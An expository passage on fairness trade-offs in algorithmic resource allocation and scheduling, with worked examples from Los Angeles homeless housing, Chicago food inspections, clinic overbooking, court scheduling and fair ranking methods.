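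By April 2026, the county was training staff to use a 19-question tool that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Homeless Services and Housing's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. Control of the system is also changing. In June, the federal housing department announced that it would suspend funding to LAHSA and the regional system, which LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026) says supports 6,221 households in permanent supportive housing. MyNewsLA's *LAHSA Declines to Continue in Key Roles for LA Region* (2026) reports that LAHSA's board then decided not to apply to continue as lead agency. In October, the regional body's members voted to put the county in charge of managing the data, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026).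 Comparing the old and new tools will require records that remain comparable after the handover.

### Why equal allocation leaves unequal outcomes

Suppose a share $b_g$ of group $g$ would have a good outcome without housing, and housing raises a member's chance by $\tau_g$ on average. If the agency houses a share $h_g$ of the group, and those people gain the group's average amount, the share with a good outcome is

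$$b_g+h_g\,\tau_g$$

If the agency houses the same share $h$ of groups A and B, their outcomes are equal only if

$$h\,(\tau_B-\tau_A)=b_A-b_B$$

The group that starts behind must therefore gain more from housing, by exactly enough to close the gap with the number of units available. An agency that controls only who gets housing cannot change $b$ or $\tau$, so the two sides will match only by coincidence. Jo and colleagues conclude that demographic parity in allocation is usually incompatible with demographic parity in outcomes.

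For example, suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would have a good outcome without housing, and housing adds 30 percentage points to anyone's chance. The groups are of equal size, and there are units for 40% of people:

| Policy | A housed | B housed | Good outcomes in A | Good outcomes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No housing | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Equal allocation | 40% | 40% | 72% | 52% |
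| Equal outcomes | 6.7% | 73.3% | 62% | 62% |

Equal allocation raises both groups by 12 points and leaves the gap between them at 20 points. Closing the gap requires the share housed in group B to exceed the share in group A by about 67 percentage points (20/30). The total number of good outcomes stays the same because a unit has the same effect in both groups, so the price of fairness is 1. However, group A ends up ten points lower than under equal allocation, and group B ten points higher.

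The agency's ability to equalise outcomes also depends on how many units it has. With units for less than a third of people, it could not close the gap even by giving them all to B. With units for 5% of people, giving them all to B would reduce the gap only from 20 points to 17. If everyone got a unit, the outcomes would be 90% for A and 70% for B, and the agency could equalise them only by refusing housing to two thirds of A. An agency that adopts outcome parity should therefore rule out leaving units empty to achieve it.

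Jo and colleagues defend outcome parity as a way to repair the discrimination that put one group behind. The opposing view is that a housing agency owes people equal help and cannot make up for everything else that affects their lives. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) consider criteria closer to this view, such as equal average improvement. In the example, equal allocation meets that criterion because each group improves by 12 points. Under equal outcomes, group A improves by 2 points and group B by 22.

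### Why an accurate vulnerability score is not enough

Prioritising the most vulnerable people helps the worse-off group, because more of its members are vulnerable. It usually does not help enough to equalise outcomes, even if the vulnerability score is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the 20-point gap arises because the groups contain different numbers of high-risk people. Without housing, a high-risk person has a 30% chance of a good outcome and a low-risk person has a 70% chance. Each group has 100 people, of whom 25 in A and 75 in B are high-risk, so the averages are the same as before, 60% and 40%. The score identifies everyone's risk correctly, and housing still raises anyone's chance of a good outcome by 30 points.

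With 80 units and 100 high-risk people, the agency gives each high-risk person an 80% chance of a unit. This places 20 units in A and 60 in B, so 66% of A and 58% of B have good outcomes, and the gap falls from 20 points to 8. With 100 units, the agency can house every high-risk person, and the gap falls to 5 points. Adding more units never closes the gap, because they go to low-risk people, most of whom are in A, and the gap grows again.

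The score measures how badly people would do without housing, but the agency also needs to know how much housing would improve their chances. Here, housing raises a high-risk person's chance only to 60%, still below the 70% that a low-risk person has without it. If housing added 40 points for high-risk people, housing all of them would give both groups a 70% chance.

In this example, people with the same score do equally well whichever group they belong to, so conditional outcome parity holds. Jo and colleagues still recommend the unconditional version for outcomes, although they often prefer conditional criteria at earlier stages. If more people in B are high-risk because of past discrimination, comparing only people with equal scores hides the effect of that discrimination.

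### What treatment effects and group membership add

Jo and colleagues proved that a policy that uses both vulnerability and treatment effects (how much each person would gain) can always match the smallest outcome gap achievable with vulnerability alone. In some cases it can make the gap smaller. But the agency has to use the extra information to reduce the gap. If it instead houses the people who would gain most, the gap can shrink or grow.

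Suppose there are now 50 units for the same 200 people. In the first scenario, 5 of the high-risk people in A and 45 of those in B have a condition that makes housing especially helpful. They would gain 50 points from housing, and everyone else would gain 10. In the second scenario, high-risk people would gain 10 points and low-risk people would gain 30.

| Who gains most, and who has priority | Good outcomes in A | Good outcomes in B | Gap |
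|---|---|---|---|
| Some high-risk people gain most; priority by vulnerability | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.5 points |
| Some high-risk people gain most; priority by gain | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Low-risk people gain most; priority by vulnerability | 61.3% | 43.8% | 17.5 points |
| Low-risk people gain most; priority by gain | 71.3% | 43.8% | 27.5 points |

In both scenarios, giving priority to the people who would gain most produces ten more good outcomes among the 200 people. It removes the gap in the first scenario and widens it by ten points in the second. An agency therefore must know who would gain most before it can tell whether this rule will promote equality.

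A policy that uses group membership directly can reduce the gap further. It can equalise outcomes exactly if there are enough units and housing could help the worse-off group enough to make up its initial disadvantage. In the example with 80 units and a 30-point gain for everyone, the agency would give about 73 units to high-risk people in B and 7 to high-risk people in A. Equally vulnerable people would then have a 98% chance of a unit in B and a 27% chance in A. Many people would call that unfair, and the law often restricts such policies.

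Jo and colleagues also show that adding other personal information, such as a person's neighbourhood, can narrow the gap even when the agency already knows everyone's vulnerability and treatment effect. In that case, the neighbourhood adds no information about what a person needs or would gain, and it helps only because it is linked to group membership. An agency that uses it this way is indirectly giving preference by group and should be ready to defend that.

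CESTTRR estimated what such policies might achieve in Los Angeles. Its researchers used past records to predict how each person would do with each type of housing, and counted an outcome as good if the person did not return to a shelter or street outreach programme within two years. They calculated the best allocation of the available housing. This allocation raised the estimated share of good outcomes by at least 1.9 percentage points over past practice, which would mean hundreds more people leaving homelessness.

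Requiring that minority groups receive housing, or have good outcomes, at rates at least as high as white people's reduced this share by at most 0.01 points. The outcome requirement changed little because the allocation without any fairness requirement already met it, so the reduction could be larger in other settings. The estimates also depend on models of what would have happened to people under a different allocation, which nobody observed. Someone who moved away and never used local services again would count as a success.

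### The worst off or those who would gain most

Under federal guidance, US communities should give scarce supportive housing to the most vulnerable people. The main argument is that people at high risk may die or suffer serious harm while they wait. Vulnerability is also easier to measure than how much a person would benefit from housing. An agency can check a risk score against what later happened to people without housing, but it cannot observe the same person's outcomes both with and without housing.

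The argument for targeting gains is that a unit given to someone it barely helps can't go to someone it would help much more. *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, by Kube, Das and Fowler, took this approach, using administrative data to predict who would become homeless again within two years and to match people to the programmes that suited them best. According to *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, the reallocation also put some recipients at a disadvantage. A policy can therefore improve the average outcome while giving some people worse help, and an agency should check who those people are before adopting it.

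Low gains can also result from the service itself. If Black residents return to homelessness more often because of how staff or landlords treat them, their measured gain from housing is lower, and a policy that targets gains will add to the harm by offering them fewer units. The incompatibility results assume that the agency cannot change how well housing works for each group. Where it can, improving the service for the group that gains less may help more than any new allocation rule.

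The choice of outcome can also decide the dispute. Someone with a severe illness may be likely to lose a home again but much less likely to die while housed. The measured benefit of housing that person is small if the agency counts returns to homelessness and large if it counts deaths.

The conflict is weaker when there are several kinds of help. CESTTRR notes that some people with high scores may succeed with less intensive support, while some with low scores may need permanent supportive housing. An agency can use vulnerability to decide whom to help first and expected gains to decide what to offer them. It cannot separate the two decisions this way when there is only one kind of help and too little of it.

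### Better predictions or more places

An agency that chooses to serve the worst off can improve its predictions or expand its capacity. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two by the share of the worst-off people that each would allow an agency to reach:

$$\text{prediction-access ratio}=\frac{\text{increase in this share from more capacity}}{\text{increase in this share from better prediction}}$$

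A ratio of 2 means a given increase in capacity reaches twice as many additional people as a given improvement in prediction. Increasing capacity is the better investment as long as it costs less than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

One study used the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to test a model that predicts how long people will be out of work. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted over a year, and the model's predictions explained 15% of the variation in their length. Selecting the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and selecting 25% found 56%. An employment service would have to select about 40% of all jobseekers to find three quarters of the long-term unemployed.

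Raising capacity by ten percentage points generally helped more than improving prediction by the same amount when the service had too few places for everyone at risk. A mathematical model gave a similar result for small increases when predictions already explained between 15% and 85% of the variation. Better prediction mattered most when the existing predictions were almost useless or almost perfect. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer people than the more complex model, so a service might do better to use the tree and spend the savings on more places.

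The VI-SPDAT had almost no predictive value, which favours improving the score. But supportive housing was also very scarce, and in the model, adding capacity has a far larger effect than improving predictions when places are very scarce and predictions have at least some value. A new questionnaire is much cheaper than a new building, so revising the survey could be worthwhile even if an extra unit would help more.

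The ratio counts the people an agency finds, regardless of how the help affects them, and it does not compare groups. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suggest extending the method to cover better prediction for one group, such as rural jobseekers. An agency could then estimate how many more people in need it would reach by collecting better data on a group for which its score works badly, and compare this with the cost of extra places.

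## Scheduling: comparing waiting times and time slots

When everyone on a list will eventually get a service, a fairness criterion has to compare when they get it. Let $T$ be the time from a fixed starting date until a person or site receives the service. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, turn two of the yes-or-no criteria into statements about the average of $T$:

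- Demographic parity: the average time to service is the same in every group. $E[T \mid G=a] = E[T \mid G=b]$.
- Equal opportunity: the average time to service is the same in every group among cases with $Y = 1$. $E[T \mid Y=1, G=a] = E[T \mid Y=1, G=b]$.

Suppose an inspector visits eight restaurants, one a day, four in the east of a city and four in the west. A plus sign marks a restaurant with a serious hygiene violation:

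| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | East + | West | West | East + | West + | East | East | West + |

Demographic parity holds, because the average visit falls on day 4.5 in both areas. Equal opportunity fails, because the inspector finds the eastern violations on day 2.5 on average and the western ones on day 6.5. If the inspector instead uses days 2 and 3 for the two western restaurants with violations, and days 5 and 8 for the other two, the western average also becomes 2.5 without moving any eastern visit.

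With a fixed number of visits a day, the average time over all visits cannot change, so one area's visits can come earlier on average only if another's come later. But the average time to find a violation can improve in every area at once, because the visits that find nothing can be moved later.

Two groups can have the same average wait even if very long waits are more common in one of them. If half of a group is served at once and the other half waits 20 days, the average is 10 days, the same as if everyone had waited 10 days. An auditor should therefore also compare the share of each group that waits longer than some limit. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* (2023) did this for waits of more than an hour at a children's hospital and found that family income affected how likely a patient was to have one.

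Comparisons of waiting times also depend on when the wait is counted from. A clinic that measures only the minutes people spend in its waiting room will miss the weeks they waited for the appointment. Wisniewski and Walker (2020), in *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments*, had seven callers pose as Black, Hispanic and white patients and phone 804 doctors' offices. The offices offered Black and Hispanic callers later appointments than they offered white callers with the same insurance.

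### Restaurant inspections in Chicago

Chicago's health department inspects more than 16,000 food businesses. In 2015, the city and its partners built a model to predict which routine inspections would find a critical violation, one of the breaches most likely to make people ill. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about each visit, including the restaurant's past violations, the age of its licence, recent burglaries nearby and the inspector assigned. To protect inspectors' identities, they are sorted in the data into six groups by how often they report critical violations.

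The developers tested the model on two months of past inspections. They scheduled the visits with the highest predicted risk first, but kept the number of visits per day and the inspector for each restaurant the same. With the new order, inspectors would have found critical violations seven days sooner on average.

Singh and colleagues repeated the exercise for 16 periods of 60 days and compared nine areas of the city. Under the original schedule, every area's average time to find a violation was close to the city average. The model's schedule found violations sooner than the city average in four areas and later in five, two of them by at least 10 days. *Open Problems in (Un)fairness of the Retail Food Safety Inspection Process* (Berger-Wolf, Howell and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's schedule also found violations in several areas later than the original schedule had.

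The cause was the inspectors. The city named the six groups after its train lines:

| Inspector group | Inspections with a critical violation | The same, only for restaurants that another group also inspected | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.8% | 40.2% | 1.56 |
| Blue | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.95 |
| Orange | 13.8% | 15.1% | 0.20 |
| Green | 9.7% | 9.2% | −0.24 |
| Yellow | 5.9% | 6.7% | −0.70 |
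| Brown | 2.5% | 2.5% | −1.31 |

The rates barely change when we compare only restaurants that more than one group visited. The groups also disagreed about the same restaurants in the direction these rates suggest, so the differences come mainly from the inspectors, not the restaurants.

The model gave these differences far more weight than any information about a restaurant. Replacing a Brown inspector with a Purple one multiplies the predicted odds of a violation by about 17, while a critical violation at the previous visit multiplies them by only 1.35. As a result, the schedule ordered the inspector groups almost exactly by strictness.

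Each inspector works in only part of the city, so this order favoured some areas. About 98% of the Purple group's inspections were in the centre, the North and the Far North. About 80% of the Brown group's were in the West, Northwest, Southwest and Far Southwest.

A schedule can achieve a low average detection time without using any information about which restaurants are dangerous. Suppose two areas have 40 restaurants each, and the city makes two visits a day for 40 days. A strict inspector finds 16 violations in one area, and a lenient inspector finds one violation in the other. If each area gets one visit a day in random order, the average detection time is 20.5 days. If all the strict inspector's visits come first, it drops to 11.7 days, with an average of 10.5 days in the strict inspector's area and 30.5 in the other.

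Much of Chicago's gain seems to have arisen this way. The areas where inspectors found violations sooner were also the areas they inspected sooner in general, whether or not they found anything.

The choice of $Y$ is also a problem. Inspectors can cite a violation or help the owner correct it on the spot, so a low citation rate does not prove that an inspector misses hazards. Singh and colleagues suspect that some restaurants that passed a Brown inspection deserve more scrutiny than many that failed a Purple one. If so, part of the seven-day improvement does not improve public health. Berger-Wolf and colleagues suggest using disease outbreak records to check separately whether inspections work.

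Singh and colleagues also looked for racial and economic gaps by linking each restaurant to the people who live around it. They found only small effects, which surprised them because Chicago is highly segregated, and they regard the result as inconclusive. The areas may have been too large to reflect segregation, or the people who live near a restaurant may not be representative of its customers.

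### Retraining the model or using it differently

Singh and colleagues first tried to make the schedule fairer by training four new models:

- The first leaves out the inspector. The gaps between inspector groups shrank, but Purple inspections still came early and Brown ones late, because other facts about a restaurant are correlated with who inspects it. The areas did not clearly benefit.
- The second, based on a method by Zafar and colleagues, limits how strongly the predictions may vary with the inspector group. The Brown group's average time became almost the same as the city's, and the four areas that had been furthest behind improved considerably.
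- The third, by Rezaei and colleagues, aims at equal opportunity but accepts only two groups. Singh and colleagues therefore put the three strictest inspector groups in one and the other three in the other. This left the model free to put Purple visits ahead of Orange ones, and the inspector groups fared less equally than under the second model.
- The fourth, by Krishnaswamy and colleagues, combines several models at random so that any group, including ones nobody has named, gets predictions reasonably close to the best possible for that group. Its results were similar to the second model's.

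All four left substantial gaps between areas. They impose fairness on a yes-or-no prediction, but this does not control the order of the scores used for scheduling.

Singh and colleagues then kept the city's model and tried different ways of using it. One approach sets the inspector's weight to zero when calculating the scores, so the city can rank the restaurants first and assign inspectors later. This worked about as well as the fourth retrained model, and some of the same gaps remained.

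The other approach sorts each inspector group's visits separately and puts them back into the days that group already had. Here is an example with a strict inspector (S) and a lenient one (L), where the numbers are predicted risks:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | S 0.50 | L 0.04 | S 0.30 | L 0.02 | S 0.60 | L 0.09 |
| Sorted by risk | S 0.60 | S 0.50 | S 0.30 | L 0.09 | L 0.04 | L 0.02 |
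| Sorted within each group | S 0.60 | L 0.09 | S 0.50 | L 0.04 | S 0.30 | L 0.02 |

Sorting all the restaurants together moves the strict inspector's average visit from day 3 to day 2, and the lenient inspector's from day 4 to day 5. Sorting within groups leaves both averages unchanged, and each inspector still visits the riskiest restaurants first. An inspector's strictness raises or lowers all of that inspector's scores together, so it doesn't change the order within the group.

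In Chicago, this made the differences between the Purple and Brown groups negligible and closed the gap between the North and the Northwest. It was the fairest way to use the model. It also keeps all of the model's information about the restaurants, whereas retraining loses some of it.

To weigh fairness against speed, Singh and colleagues calculated the average time to find a violation in the whole city, $\mu$, and in each group, $\mu_i$. They measured unfairness as

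$$d=\sum_i|\mu_i-\mu|$$

The original schedule was the fairest and the slowest. The city's model was the fastest but the least fair to inspector groups. Both ways of reusing the model were good compromises, and neither was clearly better when both speed and fairness were considered. Each retrained model had an alternative that was about as fast and fairer to areas. Since $d$ weights every area equally and does not distinguish being ahead from being behind, a city should also look at each area's average to see which areas are losing time.

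Sorting within groups also has a practical advantage. If all the Purple inspectors' visits came first, the other inspectors would have nothing to do for the first weeks and the Purple ones would have nothing to do afterwards. The city could not carry out such a schedule, so some of the apparent time savings are unattainable. Sorting within groups keeps every group's daily workload the same, although it does not account for travel between restaurants.

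### Inspections that repeat every year

The Chicago study treats each 60-day period as a separate task, but inspections recur. If every restaurant gets one visit a year at about the same time, a restaurant inspected in November is no worse off in the long run than one inspected in March. The interval between visits is then what matters. Berger-Wolf and colleagues point out that a city could also visit riskier places more often, but that the efficiency and fairness goals would then both be unclear.

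They also warn that more inspections can harm a neighbourhood as well as help it. Poorer people suffer more from food poisoning, so too few inspections leave them exposed to illness. But they often depend on a few local shops for food, and too many inspections may close those shops. A city that counts early inspection only as an advantage to the neighbourhood will overlook the risk of closures.

In *Optimizing Urban Service Allocation with Time-Constrained Restless Bandits*, Mao and Perrault (2026) plan Chicago's inspections over several years. The city must inspect each business exactly once a year, within a two-month window. If a business's window stays the same from year to year, it never goes more than about 14 months without an inspection, whatever its predicted risk.

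Their method estimates how likely each business is to fall out of compliance over time and how much an inspection would help. It then chooses the visits expected to keep businesses compliant for longest, given the windows and the number of inspections the city can carry out each month. It can also choose the windows so that businesses cannot guess the date. The largest gains reached 24% in simulations and 33% on a model fitted to Chicago's records, both from a version that could visit some businesses twice a year.

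Mao and Perrault leave fairness between groups to future work. The yearly guarantee limits how badly any area can do, but any second visits could again be concentrated in the areas with strict inspectors. A city using such a method should compare areas on both the average interval between visits and the share of second visits.

### Overbooked clinic appointments

Clinics often book two patients into one slot because they expect some patients to miss their appointments. Many clinics predict each patient's chance of attending and overbook those least likely to attend. This saves the doctor's time, but the patients who share a slot may have to wait.

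Suppose two patients share a 30-minute slot, each attends with probability 0.6, and the clinic sees them in random order if both come. A patient who attends finds the other one there with probability 0.6 and goes second half the time, so the average wait is 0.3 of a slot, or 9 minutes. The patient in the next slot may wait even longer. Both earlier patients attend with probability 0.36, and the next patient then waits a full slot, so the average wait is 10.8 minutes.

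If one racial group misses more appointments, for instance because its members have less reliable transport, they will get most of these slots. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were less likely to attend than others. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. With a leading scheduling method, Black patients would wait about 30% longer than other patients.

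Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, illustrate the problem with five patients and four slots. Patients C, D and E are Black, and A and B are not. The left-hand schedule below is theirs. The figures assume that Black patients attend with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.9, and that everyone who attends is on time:

| | Usual schedule | Alternative |
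|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | A |
| 9:30 | D and E | C |
| 10:00 | C | D and E |
| 10:30 | B | B |
| Average wait, Black patients who attend | 9.6 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Average wait, other patients who attend | 3.2 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Doctor's expected overtime | 5.8 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

In the alternative schedule, B has the slot after the overbooked one, and C has a slot with no wait. This nearly closes the gap and slightly reduces total waiting, but the doctor finishes about four minutes later on average and is idle for about four minutes more. Which schedule is better depends on how the clinic values its patients' time against its doctor's.

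Schedulers express this choice as a cost, a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. Samorani and colleagues changed the first part. Instead of everyone's waiting time, their method counts the waiting time of whichever racial group is expected to wait longest, which applies the idea of max-min fairness to time. Shanklin and colleagues compare the results with those of other remedies:

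| Method | How much longer Black patients wait | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | about 30% | – |
| Give everyone the same predicted chance of attending | 0% | 14% |
| Predict attendance without social and economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | no significant gap | 1% |

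Leaving out postcodes, employment and marital status does not remove the gap, because a patient's past missed appointments still correlate with race. It also raises the cost by making the predictions less accurate. Changing the objective works better because the clinic can still use accurate predictions to identify which combinations of patients will cause delays. In Chicago, too, changing how the predictions were used worked better than removing information from the model.

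The developers of the objective that ignores race have assessed it differently. Samorani and colleagues conclude that it fails to achieve both efficiency and fairness. Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, say that it largely avoids the trade-off between the two. An organisation that is not allowed to use race would have to decide whether a gap of 8% is acceptable.

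The race-aware method can give one of two patients with the same attendance record a worse slot because of race, and that patient might object. It also does nothing specific for a white patient who misses appointments because of poor transport. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a supposedly colour-blind schedule perpetuates an existing disadvantage, and that long waits can discourage people from seeking care, which leads to more missed appointments. They wrote in 2022 that US rules on the explicit use of race covered housing, lending and hiring but not healthcare, and that the law on correcting unequal effects was often unclear. A clinic would need current legal advice before adopting the method.

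Offering transport or a choice of times may be the cheapest solution if patients miss appointments because they cannot get to the clinic, since it could raise attendance and reduce the need for overbooking. The comparison takes attendance rates as given. It also uses data from one clinic, so the same change of objective could involve a larger trade-off elsewhere.

### Short jobs first or random order

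A schedule can favour people with shorter tasks even when it uses no predictions about them. Suppose one clerk has to complete jobs of 1, 2 and 9 minutes. Doing them from shortest to longest gives the lowest total completion time. The jobs finish after 1, 3 and 12 minutes, which adds up to 16.

Niu, Totschnig and Vetta (2022), in *Fair Algorithm Design*, define a fair schedule as one that ignores the length of the jobs. On one machine, this means a random order. Any other job then comes before a given job half the time, so a job of length $d_i$ finishes on average after

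$$c_i=d_i+\frac{D-d_i}{2}=\frac{D+d_i}{2}$$

where $D$ is the total length of all jobs. The three averages are 6.5, 7 and 10.5 minutes, which add up to 24. Since a lower total is better here, the price of fairness is the fair total divided by the lowest possible total, 24/16 or 1.5.

The price can be much higher. With nine 1-minute jobs and one 1,000-minute job, the total is 1,054 minutes under shortest-first and averages 5,549.5 minutes under random order, so the price is about 5.3. With $n$ jobs, the price approaches $(n+1)/2$ as one job becomes much longer than the others, because each short job has an even chance of waiting for the long one.

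The long job gains almost nothing from a random order. It finishes after 1,004.5 minutes on average, compared with 1,009 under shortest-first. Shortest-first delays its owner by less than half a per cent and can spare everyone else hours of waiting.

Niu and colleagues turn this observation into a general rule. They call a schedule $\varepsilon$-fair if nobody's expected completion time is more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ longer than in a random order. Their method puts some of the shortest jobs first, in order of length, and the rest in random order after them. If the jobs at the front have a total length of $A$, one of the remaining jobs finishes on average after

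$$A+\frac{D-A+d_i}{2}=\frac{D+d_i+A}{2}$$

Dividing this by the random-order average gives $1+A/(D+d_i)$, which is less than $1+A/D$. The method is therefore $\varepsilon$-fair if the jobs at the front make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total work. Niu and colleagues proved that no schedule built from priority groups is both fairer and faster than the best schedule of this form.

For the jobs of 1, 2 and 9 minutes:

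| Order | 1-minute job | 2-minute job | 9-minute job | Total | Price | Largest delay compared with random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 24 | 1.5 | – |
| 1-minute job first, others random | 1 | 7.5 | 11 | 19.5 | 1.22 | 7% |
| Shortest first | 1 | 3 | 12 | 16 | 1 | 14% |

A delay of at most 7% for anyone removes more than half of the extra cost. In general, the price of an $\varepsilon$-fair schedule is at most about

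$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}+1+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

however many jobs there are. This is 6.0 for a tolerated delay of 5%, 3.5 for 10% and 2.1 for 25%. With 100 jobs, a strictly random order can have a price of about 50. Niu and colleagues also give examples in which the price is at least $1/(4\varepsilon)+1/2$, so the bound leaves little room for improvement. The same guarantee holds when several machines share the work.

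Because the limit applies to every individual, no group's average wait can be more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ longer than in a random order, even if nobody thought to check that group. But the method doesn't equalise waiting times between groups. If patients who need an interpreter have longer appointments, shortest-first will tend to put them last, and the other patients will get most of the time saved.

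The answer also depends on whether we measure the time until a job finishes or until it starts. In random order, the 1-minute job waits an average of 5.5 minutes to start, the 2-minute job 5 minutes and the 9-minute job only 1.5, because only the two shorter jobs can delay it. Under shortest-first, the waits are 0, 1 and 3 minutes. Total waiting is therefore 12 minutes in random order and 4 under shortest-first, a ratio of 3, compared with 1.5 for completion times. The wait to start is usually the more natural measure for a patient, and the completion time for someone who needs a finished document.

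It is debatable whether ignoring a job's length is fair. A long job delays everyone behind it, which seems a good reason to put it later, but people often cannot choose how much time they need. Niu and colleagues' measure leaves this question to the user, who can replace random order with another schedule that people already accept as fair and limit the delay relative to that schedule.

### Court dates that people can keep

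Earlier is usually better for inspections and repairs, but the best time for a court hearing depends on the person. A defendant who works nights or relies on buses may be able to attend at ten in the morning but not at three in the afternoon, and missing the hearing can lead to arrest. Even if two groups' hearings are at the same time of day on average, one group could be much less able to attend.

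Dinh, Kotary and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules*, therefore measure benefit by how well a slot suits a defendant, which they treat as the probability of attending. If $y_{ij}$ is this value for person $i$ in slot $j$, and the schedule gives person $i$ the slot $j(i)$, a group's benefit is its average:

$$u_g=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i\in g}y_{i\,j(i)}$$

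The court then must choose between schedules that suit different groups. Dinh and colleagues order the groups from lowest benefit to highest and add up the benefits with decreasing weights. With two groups, the lower benefit has a weight of 1 and the higher 0.5. This is an ordered weighted average, in which the weights depend on the order of the benefits, so whichever group is worse off counts more.

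Suppose a court can choose between four schedules for two groups of equal size:

| Schedule | Attendance, night workers | Attendance, day workers | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 93% | 1.43 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 1.25 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 1.35 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 59% | 82% | 1.41 | 1.000 |

Maximising total attendance leads to schedule 1, which suits night workers badly. A court that looks only at the worse-off group has no reason to prefer schedule 3 to schedule 2, although day workers gain and nobody loses. Dinh and colleagues reject that rule for this reason. Full max-min fairness, which also compares the second-lowest benefit, leads to schedule 3. The ordered weighted average gives schedule 4, because a loss of one percentage point for night workers brings a gain of seven for day workers. Someone who thinks the worse-off group should never give up anything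 would have to choose different weights.

Courts rarely know which times suit defendants, so a model has to predict this from facts such as working hours, childcare and access to transport. Dinh and colleagues train the model on the quality of the final schedule rather than the accuracy of its predictions. The model predicts how well each slot suits each person, a standard matching algorithm assigns the slots, and the ordered weighted average of the groups' true benefits determines how the model is adjusted. Prediction errors that would give someone an unsuitable slot therefore affect training more than errors that leave the schedule unchanged.

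The researchers found no suitable court records, so they created artificial data based on census figures and interviews with court-scheduling experts. Each test case has 12 defendants and 12 slots. The table shows how far the method fell short of the best possible schedule:

| Groups compared by | Trained on 25 sets of defendants | Trained on 4,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 9.2% | under 10% |
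| Employment | 13.8% | under 10% |
| Access to transport | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Working hours | 12.1% | 11% |

With 4,000 sets to learn from, the shortfall was 6.1 percentage points smaller than with the two-step approach for groups defined by employment, and 4 points for groups defined by access to transport. The advantage was smaller in the other two comparisons. Dinh and colleagues explain that almost any method gives a good result when groups want different slots. The method also did better than the alternatives with only 25 sets (300 defendants) to learn from, which is useful because courts would find such data hard to collect.

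These results show that the training method works on a problem its designers constructed, in which they chose how strongly working hours and transport affect people's preferences. The results therefore don't establish that the method would raise attendance in a real court.

The artificial data also measure something slightly different from attendance, because each person's values add up to 1 across the 12 slots. Someone who could come at any time would have a value of only 1/12 for each slot, while someone free at a single time would have a value of 1 for that slot. The flexible person would then look badly served by every schedule, even though they would certainly attend. A court using the method would need to estimate separately, for each slot, the chance that a person attends. It could start by asking defendants which times they can manage, instead of inferring this from their job or family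 circumstances.

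## Training a fair model or reordering its output

Practitioners can apply a fairness criterion to a model's training data, to its training objective, or to how its scores are used. In Chicago, changing how the city used its inspection scores worked better than retraining the model. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for rankings in general.

### Data, training or output

iFair, a method that Zehlike and colleagues describe, changes the data. It rewrites the records so that two people who differ only in a trait such as race end up with nearly the same record. Developers can then train any model on the new records. However, the rewritten features may mean nothing to the experts who chose the original ones. The method also aims to treat similar individuals alike, so it does not directly control the gap between groups.

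Training methods add an unfairness penalty to the model's objective. DELTR, for example, penalises a model if members of the protected group have a lower average chance of being ranked first than everyone else. In one test it predicted the first-year results of engineering students, and students in the protected group did better than others with the same admissions score. Including group membership as an input made the ranking fairer and more accurate.

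Anyone can see the effect of reordering by comparing the list before and after. To see the effect of a training penalty, a developer has to train a second model without it. But whoever reorders a list must know each person's group at that point, whereas a training penalty requires group labels only during training. Zehlike and colleagues also say that training balances accuracy and fairness better, because the model learns both together.

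### Drawing a ranking from scores

Training adjusts a model in small steps, which is awkward if the model's output is a sorted list. A slightly higher score usually changes nothing, then suddenly moves someone up a whole position. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by turning scores into probabilities. It fills the list from the top, each time drawing one of the remaining candidates with a probability that rises with their score. If $h_i$ is the score of the candidate in position $i$, the probability of a whole order of $n$ candidates is

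$$P(\text{order})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{h_i}}{e^{h_i}+e^{h_{i+1}}+\cdots+e^{h_n}}$$

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay have scores $h$ for which $e^h$ is 5, 3 and 2. Dana comes first with probability 5/10. Eli then comes second with probability 3/5, so the order Dana, Eli, Fay has probability 0.3. Doubling all three scores changes these values to 25, 9 and 4 and raises Dana's chance of first place to 66%. A wider spread of scores therefore makes the ranking less random.

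Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train such a model to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left[U_q-\lambda D_q\right]$$

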